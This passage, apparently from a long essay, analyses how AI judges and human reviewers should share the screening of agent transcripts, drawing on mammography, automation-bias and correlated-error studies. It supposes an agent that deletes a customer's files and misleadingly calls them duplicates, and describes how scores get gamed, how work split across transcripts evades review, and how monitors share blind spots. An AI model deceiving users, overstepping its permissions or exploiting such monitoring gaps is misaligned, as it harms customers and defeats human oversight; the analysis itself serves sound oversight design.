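The evidence is weaker for letting a judge pass items that nobody reads. In MASAI and PRAIM, at least one person read every mammogram. The evidence for automatic passes comes from simulations and from PRAIM's estimate of what would have happened with them. Most companies cannot have people read all 10,000 transcripts a day, so they would be relying on the least certain part of the mammography evidence.

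Double reading could be useful within the gray zone. Suppose two of the running example's imperfect reviewers read the same transcript, with prices unchanged. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, which is optimistic.

| Rule | Violations missed | Harmless transcripts blocked | Expected cost at a score of 0.10 | Expected cost at a score of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 5% | 17.25 | 36.75 |
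| Both must agree to block | 36% | 0.25% | 28.11 | 64.09 |
| Either can block | 4% | 9.75% | 16.39 | 19.41 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 10.4% | 0.7% | 16.11 | 26.67 |

At a score of 0.10, arbitration is slightly better than letting either reviewer block, because most of the transcripts are harmless and arbitration prevents many false alarms. At 0.30, violations are common enough that letting either reviewer block is clearly better. Breast screening is closer to the 0.10 case, since only 1.6% of the women in Warren and colleagues' study had cancer, even with more than three years of follow-up.

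A second reviewer can also change which transcripts are worth reviewing. At 0.30, automatic blocking costs 35 per transcript. A single reviewer doesn't improve on that, but two reviewers save about 16. If the company can do 400 reviews a day, it should still use 300 of them for single reviews at 0.10. The other 100 would save only 55 a day as single reviews at 0.02, but about 780 if pairs of reviewers checked 50 transcripts at 0.30. The benefit will be smaller if the reviewers tend to miss the same violations, but two reviewers are still better than automatic blocking at 0.30 as long as the share of violations that both miss is below about 14%.

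## How well reviewers judge the cases sent to them

In the running example, reviewers miss 20% of violations and wrongly block 5% of harmless transcripts. These figures are invented, but the value of a gray zone depends heavily on them, so an organisation needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases the judge sends them, which can be very different from their accuracy on ordinary cases. If both kinds of error are equally bad, escalating a case improves the decision only when the reviewer is more likely than the judge to be right about it. Reviewers who are less accurate than the judge overall can still meet this condition, because the judge escalates the cases that are hardest for it.

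### Worse on average, better on the doubtful cases

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study in which an AI fact-checker and people recruited online separately judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and produced up to 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched it. The human verdict was the majority of about five ratings per sentence.

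| Sentences | Number | AI accuracy | Accuracy of the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| AI confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

On the doubtful sentences, the reviewers' accuracy fell by 11 points, while the AI system's fell by more than 30. Sending those 280 sentences to reviewers raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. That gain is the escalation rate (14.6%) multiplied by the reviewers' 10.8-point lead over the AI system on the escalated sentences.

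The researchers picked 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones. Reviewing the 280 sentences took about 1,540 ratings and left the system with about 30 fewer errors, or one for every 50 ratings. Using one reviewer per sentence would take fewer ratings, but individuals were right only 75.1% of the time across the whole set, compared with 80.6% for the majority.

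### What reviewers should see

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI system could help people judge the sentences it was unsure about. Nine groups of reviewers saw different parts of its output, and a tenth group worked without help. Accuracy on the 280 sentences improved significantly only when reviewers saw the system's search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence, without its reasoning or verdict.

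| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI system | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly lower than without help |

Reviewers who saw the AI system's verdicts and reasoning relied on them too much. They did best when the system was right, but the errors they copied from it cancelled out most of the benefit. Showing reviewers only the search results, or two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, avoided this problem but didn't help either.

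In a further round, reviewers had the evidence, and their majority judgment was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. This brought the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The evidence probably doesn't account for the whole rise, because people from earlier rounds, who had practice, could take part again. When the researchers later tested practised reviewers without any help, the combined system reached 90.3%, even with fewer ratings per sentence.

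By then, individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, although some people may have seen the same sentences before. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and reviewers who saw the AI system's reasoning, verdicts and confidence were less accurate than those who worked alone. A company that tests its review screen on new staff should therefore test it again once they are experienced.

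### Following wrong advice

Experts also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

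| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well the radiologists would have done without one. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often when reading these images with the system.

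The readers didn't simply copy the system, though. On the mammograms of 14 healthy women that the system had wrongly marked, they raised fewer false alarms with the system than without it. They had become more reluctant to flag cancer in both groups, which may explain part of the drop in sensitivity. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the test was small and included many AI errors, and that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

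Reviewers can also be misled by a colleague's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied second readers who knew the first reader's opinion. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was an AI system rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the system raised more false alarms. A company that hides the judge's verdict from its reviewers should therefore hide other reviewers' verdicts as well.

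A common suggestion is to have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the AI verdict. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Recording an opinion first doesn't eliminate over-reliance, however. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), more than 200 dermatologists each classified 24 cases and could change each answer after seeing AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7.

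At those rates, advice helps only if it is right more than 70% of the time. The AI system in the DeepMind study was right on 60.5% of the sentences it escalated, so its advice on them would have lowered reviewers' accuracy by about one percentage point. The rates come from different people doing a different task, but the calculation shows why a judge's verdict is least useful in the gray zone, where it is least reliable.

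In the running example, reviewers of gray-zone transcripts should therefore see the log and the relevant passages, but not the judge's score or verdict. A second-look alert like the one in the German screening study differs because it appears only when the score is very high.

### Approving one command after another

Reviewers who work alone can also be far worse than the running example assumes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and had to approve or refuse permission requests. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check described earlier, blocked 89% of the same commands.

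The testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them. The testers also stopped 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may also have got through more requests. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

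A refusal rate of 13.6% means that *b*, the share of violations that such reviewers miss, is 0.864. If they also wrongly blocked 5% of harmless transcripts, the boundary formulas would give a lower boundary of 0.106 and an upper one of 0.089 in the running example. Because the lower boundary would be above the upper one, a review would not be worthwhile at any score. If they never blocked a harmless transcript, a gray zone would remain between 0.074 and 0.093, but none of the six groups falls inside it. A company that kept sending these reviewers 1,200 transcripts a day would pay about 7,100 a day more than it would with no reviewers.

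This result probably understates how well a dedicated review team would do. The permission requests interrupted the testers while they were writing code. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the requests were the test. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would have stopped a harmless one.

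Data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The way a system asks for approval may matter more than the number of hours people work. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. They may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, but the higher rejection rate at least suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission requests. A reviewer who opens a transcript to judge it is in a better position than a programmer who wants to dismiss a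 dialogue box.

### Why mammogram readers hold up better

Psychologists have known since the Second World War that people watching a radar screen detect fewer targets after about half an hour. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a remedy in English breast screening. Both readers usually go through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so if they tire, the last women in the batch would get two tired readers. If the second reader started from the other end, every woman would get at least one fresh reader.

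The researchers randomly assigned batches to the two arrangements. The trial included 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women.

| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, apparently because there was no loss of detection to prevent. Over 40 cases, the share of women an individual reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, but the share with a detected cancer didn't change.

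A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the readers might not have had time to tire. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's data to follow readers through up to 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening. The average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds and the recall rate from 4.66% to 3.24%, while sensitivity stayed the same, so readers raised fewer false alarms without missing more cancers.

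Anthropic's testers and the mammogram readers both flagged less over time. For the mammogram readers, the decline was mostly in flags on healthy women, perhaps because they had started out so cautious that they recalled women with minimal signs of cancer. They were also trained specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year, had their results audited, and could take as long as they liked over each image. Their mistakes could harm patients. Speed may be especially important. In a study of airport baggage screeners that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, detection declined over time only when bags arrived quickly.

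In Norwegian data, the same change in behaviour came with fewer detected cancers. Over the first 100 cases in a session, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 examinations and detected cancers by 0.2 per 1,000, or one fewer cancer detected for every 50 false alarms avoided. The researchers didn't check whether radiologists had put difficult cases off until later. Still, a company shouldn't assume that reviewers who flag less over time are only avoiding false alarms.

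### When violations are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. People who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. The effect could also help explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly, since nearly all the requests they saw were harmless.

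Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at a US hospital missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, where only about 1% of cases showed cancer even with these additions. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

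The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the second session was a study and no patient depended on it. But that would probably make them less careful, and they still found more cancers. They also raised more false alarms (27% against 20%), though this difference could be due to chance.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a larger shift in Sweden. They took 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and had three radiologists read them again in pairs.

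| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
| New reading, half with cancer | 81% | 67% |
| New reading with AI advice | 75% | 86% |

The new readers couldn't see earlier mammograms, which probably contributed to the false alarms. The last row is also relevant to over-reliance, because the AI system's advice drew the radiologists back towards the threshold the researchers had chosen for ordinary screening, even though cancer was much more common in this set.

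The effect may be weaker for reviewers who never find out whether they were right. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe several experiments in which the effect appeared only when people got feedback after each decision. People learn from feedback how rare targets are, because they are repeatedly told that "nothing here" was the right answer. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline cases as targets. A company therefore can't apply a figure from radiology to its own reviewers.

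### A wider gray zone dilutes the queue

The gray zone determines how common violations are in the reviewers' queue. In the running example, 2% of all transcripts contain violations, but the share in the queue is much higher.

| Scores sent to reviewers | Transcripts a day | Violations | Share with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 | 550 | 125 | 23% |
| 0.10 only | 300 | 30 | 10% |
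| 0.02 and 0.10 | 1,200 | 48 | 4% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

With the example's imperfect reviewers, the cheapest gray zone contains the 1,200 transcripts at 0.02 and 0.10. It saves 8,820 a day compared with having no reviewers, while reviewing only the 300 at 0.10 saves 8,325. Both figures assume that reviewers miss 20% of violations in either queue.

Suppose instead that reviewers miss 20% of violations when a tenth of the queue contains them, but 25% when only 4% does. This increase is hypothetical, but Wolfe's results suggest one of about this size. The larger queue then saves only about 7,620 a day, less than the smaller one. The 900 additional transcripts bring almost no benefit, and they make reviewers miss more violations among the other 300. Reviewers might also raise fewer false alarms when violations are rarer, but even if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 4%, the smaller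 queue would still be slightly better.

Putting the transcripts with a 0.02 probability of a violation in a separate queue would keep them from affecting how well reviewers judge the others. But only one transcript in 50 in that queue would contain a violation, and reviewing the queue is worthwhile only if reviewers miss less than about 25% of the violations. A company that changes its escalation thresholds should therefore remeasure its reviewers' error rates.

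### Breaks, shifts and reading order

Limits on session length are common where people search for rare dangers. EU rules, for instance, require airport baggage screeners to take regular breaks from the screen. But the evidence for short sessions is weak. One airport study cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time with screeners who worked for up to an hour and could choose when to stop. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats.

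Compulsory breaks can do some harm. After a break of 20 minutes or more, mammogram readers again recalled more healthy women. The researchers recommend letting readers read up to 200 cases without a break if they want to. That advice is reasonable for specialists who set their own pace, but it may not suit reviewers with a strict hourly quota.

The case for limiting whole shifts is stronger. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of trainee radiologists who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. Serious discrepancies between their first report and the final one rose from 1% earlier in the shift to 2% in the last two hours. A much larger study of 2.9 million examinations also found that serious discrepancies were more common in longer shifts, later in shifts and on days with more work. Both studies are observational, and the cases that arrive late in a shift may be different, but the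 results agree.

Changing the order in which a second reviewer sees the cases takes almost no extra work, but the English trial gives no reason to expect a benefit. It might help a team whose detection rate falls during a session, so it makes sense to check for that first.

### Planting cases with known answers

Airports project images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tell screeners afterwards that the threat was not real. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the real images contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 planted targets per 250 real images and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In earlier experiments, several other remedies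 failed, including a forced delay before answering and showing each image in two halves.

The planted targets helped only when they resembled the real ones. In another experiment, students looked for two different letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A company that plants only cases of deleted folders would therefore do little to help its reviewers spot agents that mislead users.

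Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less encouraging results. They compared two observers per image with one observer who also saw many planted targets, using artificial images that resembled tumours in one of their two experiments. In that experiment, planting targets increased both detections and false alarms, with no convincing evidence that people got better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe concluded that the method wasn't worth a clinical trial. It could still be useful when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as in the running example, because it makes reviewers more willing to flag.

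Planting on this scale takes a lot of work. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the planted images raised the share of targets from 10% to 25%. If the company reviews 400 cases a day, 32 of them violations, it would need to add about 90 planted cases a day to reach the same share. Reviewing these at 5 each would cost 450 a day, and making them would cost extra. Each percentage point off the miss rate saves 160 a day, so the miss rate would have to fall by about three points for planting to break even, provided that false alarms didn't rise.

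It is worth planting a smaller number of cases just to measure the miss rate. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported recognising a planted case during normal work, so planted cases can show how people perform when they don't know they are being tested. Four planted violations a day would give the company 100 in 25 working days. If reviewers missed 20 of them, the true miss rate would probably be between 13% and 29%.

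That range is still wide enough to affect the boundaries. At a miss rate of 13%, the upper boundary would be about 0.37 and the 150 transcripts at 0.30 should go to reviewers, but at 29% it would be about 0.22 and the system should block them. The company should therefore plant cases that resemble the transcripts near that boundary, since a miss rate measured on obvious violations would understate how often reviewers miss the less obvious ones that matter for this decision.

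## When judge and reviewer make the same mistakes

A reviewer can't correct a mistake that they also make. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files and explains, in a confident, professional tone, that they were duplicates. If the explanation convinces the judge, the transcript gets a low score and passes without anyone reading it. If the explanation leaves the judge unsure, the transcript goes to a reviewer, who may also find it convincing.

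Let the judge and the reviewer have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently. The chance that both err on the same case is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *r* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

If the judge and the reviewer are each wrong 10% of the time, both err on 1% of cases when *r* is 0 and on 5.5% when *r* is 0.5. At 0.5, the reviewer is wrong on 10% of all cases but on 55% of those the judge gets wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate the share of one party's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing. In this example, that share falls from 90% to 45% as *r* rises from 0 to 0.5.

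### Language models often err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |

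Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade weaker models, the grades were too high because wrong answers that both models gave counted as correct.

These percentages describe cases where both models are wrong. A judge that can only pass or block can be wrong in only one way on a given case, so for screening, how often both are wrong matters more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Each judge was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which is close to what the formula gives for two judges that are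 each wrong 8% of the time.

The overlap can be greatest among confident verdicts, which a threshold does not escalate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three inexpensive language models judged the items on which JEV had made its most confident errors. They repeated JEV's answer in 96% of their verdicts, against about 50% expected from independent errors. Repeats were most common in JEV's top confidence band, which a cascade accepts without review. Some of these "errors" may be disputable, since most were on items where the human raters had disagreed. The overlap also depends on the task and the second judge. In the JudgeBench comparison described earlier, GPT-6 repeated only 15 of JEV's 75 errors.

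### What a panel's agreement is worth

Some organisations use a panel of judges and escalate a case when the judges disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 sentence pairs. Each model classified the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. One hundred people had also classified each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

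If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

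Hossain and colleagues found that ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth only 3.5 independent votes. They warn that this number doesn't predict the accuracy of the majority vote. Pairwise correlations can also understate the risk that a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that, in a comparison of 67 models on open-ended questions, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied.

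In Kohli's results, all nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and their shared verdict was wrong on 29 of those, or 9%. With independent judges, that share would have been about 0.02%. Escalating every pair on which the judges disagreed would have caught 90% of the majority's errors, but it would have sent 68% of all pairs to reviewers. Escalating the same number of pairs at random would have caught 68% of the errors.

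Judges that share a preference can agree on the wrong answer. If they all favour long answers, none may object when the longer one is wrong. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three recent models diagnose students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. The models agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human consensus at only 0.52 to 0.60. Their majority vote agreed with the human consensus at 0.57.

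Cases where automated judges disagree also tend to be difficult for human reviewers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a study of riddle answers, people disagreed more often on the answers where the two judges disagreed. The judges shared about two thirds of their errors, so comparing their verdicts could reveal only the remaining third.

### How much people and models overlap

For an escalation threshold, the errors a judge shares with its human reviewers matter more than the errors models share with each other, but they have been measured less often. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues allows an estimate. On the sentences the AI system was unsure about, people working alone were wrong somewhat more often when the system was wrong than when it was right, which implies a correlation of only about 0.1 between their errors and the system's. This is encouraging for review within the gray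 zone, but it doesn't show whether people would catch the system's confident errors.

The figures for mammography are much higher. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader, a person or an AI system, had missed, but only 13 of the 316 that the first reader had marked. Dutch results from Duijm and colleagues show a similar pattern for two radiologists. A single radiologist found 63.9% of the cancers, so two whose errors were independent should together have found 87%. Pairs who settled their differences by discussion found 68.6%.

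| Who judged first and second | Second wrong when first was right | Second wrong when first was wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fact-checker, then people (Jain and colleagues) | 29% | 38% | 0.1 |
| AI system or radiologist, then radiologist (*Human–AI interaction*) | 4% | 62% | 0.6 |
| Radiologist, then radiologist (Duijm and colleagues) | about 7% | about 87% | 0.8 |

The last row assumes that both radiologists miss the same number of cancers. In both mammography studies, the second reader could see the first opinion, which raises the correlation. The Dutch study also counted cancers that appeared up to two years after screening, some of which nobody could have seen at the time.

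Other studies suggest that people and models have partly different weaknesses. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared physicians with several language models. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, an individual physician still named it in 30 to 38% of cases. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either an AI system or human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI system missed and 21 mm for cancers the human readers missed. But weaknesses may overlap more in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that rewording a problem often changed the accuracy of people and of 46 open models in similar ways.

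### Measuring the overlap

A company can measure the overlap by having reviewers read a random sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, then comparing both sets of verdicts with trusted labels. Here is a fictional result for 200 violations in the running example. The judge misses a violation if it scores the transcript below 0.091, the best cut-off between passing and blocking when there are no reviewers.

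| | Reviewer catches it | Reviewer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge catches it | 145 | 20 | 165 |
| Judge misses it | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The reviewers miss 20% of violations overall, as before. If their misses were independent of the judge's, both would miss the same 7 violations, but here both miss the same 20. The correlation between their misses and the judge's is 0.43. Reviewers miss 57% of the violations that the judge misses and 12% of the others.

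This changes which transcripts are worth reviewing. When reviewers missed 20% of violations at every score, the cheapest gray zone contained the transcripts scored 0.02 and 0.10. Suppose they miss 57% of violations at 0.02 and 12% at the higher scores. Reviewing the 900 transcripts at 0.02 then costs about 2,850 a day more than letting them pass, while reviewing the 150 at 0.30 saves about 1,500 a day compared with blocking them. The gray zone should move up to the groups at 0.10 and 0.30, which reduces reviews from 1,200 a day to 450.

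The 57% in the second row comes from only 35 violations, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%. That is precise enough for this decision, because reviews at 0.02 are worthwhile only if reviewers miss less than about 25% of violations, and the whole range is above that. A similar table for harmless transcripts would show how often the judge and reviewers raise the same false alarms.

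The trusted labels have to come from a better source than another ordinary reading. If the labellers share a blind spot with the judge and the reviewers, violations that all of them miss never enter the table. In cancer screening, for example, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports 616 cancers found by the first reader and 82 more by the second, and *Screening mammography* gives similar detection figures for Danish-style first, second and consensus readings. Neither includes the cancers that both readers missed. Planted violations avoid this problem because they are known in advance, whether or not anyone catches them.

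Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to check for shared errors without labels. Two models each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. A company could ask whether an agent had permission to delete a folder and, separately, whether it lacked permission. The check gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

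### Hard cases or a shared bias

Errors can be correlated simply because some cases are hard for both the judge and the reviewer. Suppose each gets 2% of easy cases and 42% of hard cases wrong, and one case in five is hard. Each then gets 10% of all cases wrong. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both err on 3.6% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall, and the correlation is 0.28. If the company measured a joint error rate of 5.5%, difficulty would explain a little over half of the excess.

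There is good evidence that difficulty matters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had classified texts. In the seven where people agreed with each other most, their average agreement was 0.61, and nearly all the models had agreement with people between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, agreement between people was 0.28, and agreement between models and people fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

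But difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the overlap between models. When Kohli sorted items by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty accounted for 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting on the main dataset. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of weaker models. Adjusting for it left the correlation between the leading models almost unchanged on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Some items may still be hard for strong models in ways that neither measure captures. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), for example, people did worst on maths and reasoning puzzles and best on images, while models did the reverse.

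A company can look for shared bias in three ways. It can group cases by how often independent reviewers disagree and measure the overlap in errors within each group. It can check whether the shared errors lean in one direction, as in Kohli's data, where wrong verdicts of "contradiction" made up half the errors on items that all nine judges got wrong. It can also change a suspected cause, for instance by rewriting an agent's polished explanation in plain words, and see whether both the judge and new reviewers change their verdicts.

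### Reducing the overlap

Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. When Kohli kept only one judge per developer, the panel's value fell to 1.9 votes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07, but mixing them didn't reliably improve the verdicts. On one dataset, the mixed panel of 11 was right on 91.5% of pairs and the three strongest judges were right on 93.3%. On a harder dataset, the mixed panel did better than those three.

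A second judge's accuracy can matter more than its independence. Gorbett and colleagues judged claims using classifiers that read models' internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the two classifiers from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

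Hiding the judge's verdict from reviewers stops them from copying it and from counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated an AI prediction as independent of what they had seen, even though both came partly from the same image. They conclude that it is usually better to give a case to a person alone or to AI alone than to a person with AI advice. If reviewers must see a first opinion, they should know where it came from. In *Human–AI interaction*, telling second readers whether the first reader was AI or human raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

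Hiding the verdict doesn't help when the transcript is misleading. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) show in *JABER* how repeated checks can then create false confidence. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and we assume checkers approve 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. After two approvals, the label appears to have a 95% chance of being right. But if a shared bias makes the checkers approve 90% of wrong labels too, the chance is still 70%, however many approve.

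Yang and colleagues recommend asking for a new label instead of another check when the two would respond differently to the bias. In simulations, their method for choosing between these steps modestly reduced the combined cost of errors and checks, by about 5% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately. A new label won't help if the same misleading explanation persuades the new labeller.

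A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the judge needs to look at different evidence. Before reading the agent's explanation for the deleted files, the reviewer could compare the folder's contents before and after the deletion, or ask the customer whether the files were duplicates.

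## How thresholds get gamed, and what limits it

A threshold gives people a reason to change which cases fall on each side of it. The person being judged may alter the case, a grader may alter the score, and the operator may move the threshold. Each leaves different traces in the data.

### Staying just under the line

Banks in the United States must report every cash transaction above $10,000. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) describes how money launderers who know the rule split large deposits into smaller ones. This leaves a cluster of deposits just under the limit, which is itself evidence of splitting. Since 1996, banks have also had to report anything they consider suspicious, and several deposits of slightly less than $10,000 can qualify.

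*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour as a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and a "Contestant" can then alter a case before it is judged. The Contestant alters a case that would be rejected whenever getting it accepted is worth more than the effort or money required. For example, if a school favoured applicants from homes with many books, parents could buy books that nobody reads. A feature that predicts well is therefore of little use if it is easy to fake.

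The researchers tested the idea on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Some features are hard for a spammer to change, since a message meant to spread malware is pointless without its link. A classifier that used rough estimates of how hard features were to change was more accurate than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming.

If everyone can lower their score at the same cost, the operator can compensate by moving the boundary. Suppose that in the running example, avoiding review is worth 10 to an agent's developer, and each reduction of 0.001 in a transcript's score costs 1. Developers will pay to move any transcript less than 0.01 above the lower boundary. If the company moves the boundary from 0.019 to 0.009, only transcripts that originally scored below 0.019 are worth moving, so the same ones pass as before the gaming. But a developer whose harmless transcript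 scores 0.015 must now pay to lower its score or accept a review.

If an agent's work is split across many short transcripts, each can look harmless by itself. Moving the escalation threshold doesn't fix this, so the judge should also score everything the agent did for one customer together.

### Training a model against the judge

A judge can be confidently wrong about some answers, such as elaborate ones. Training a model to earn the judge's approval can unintentionally steer the model towards those answers.

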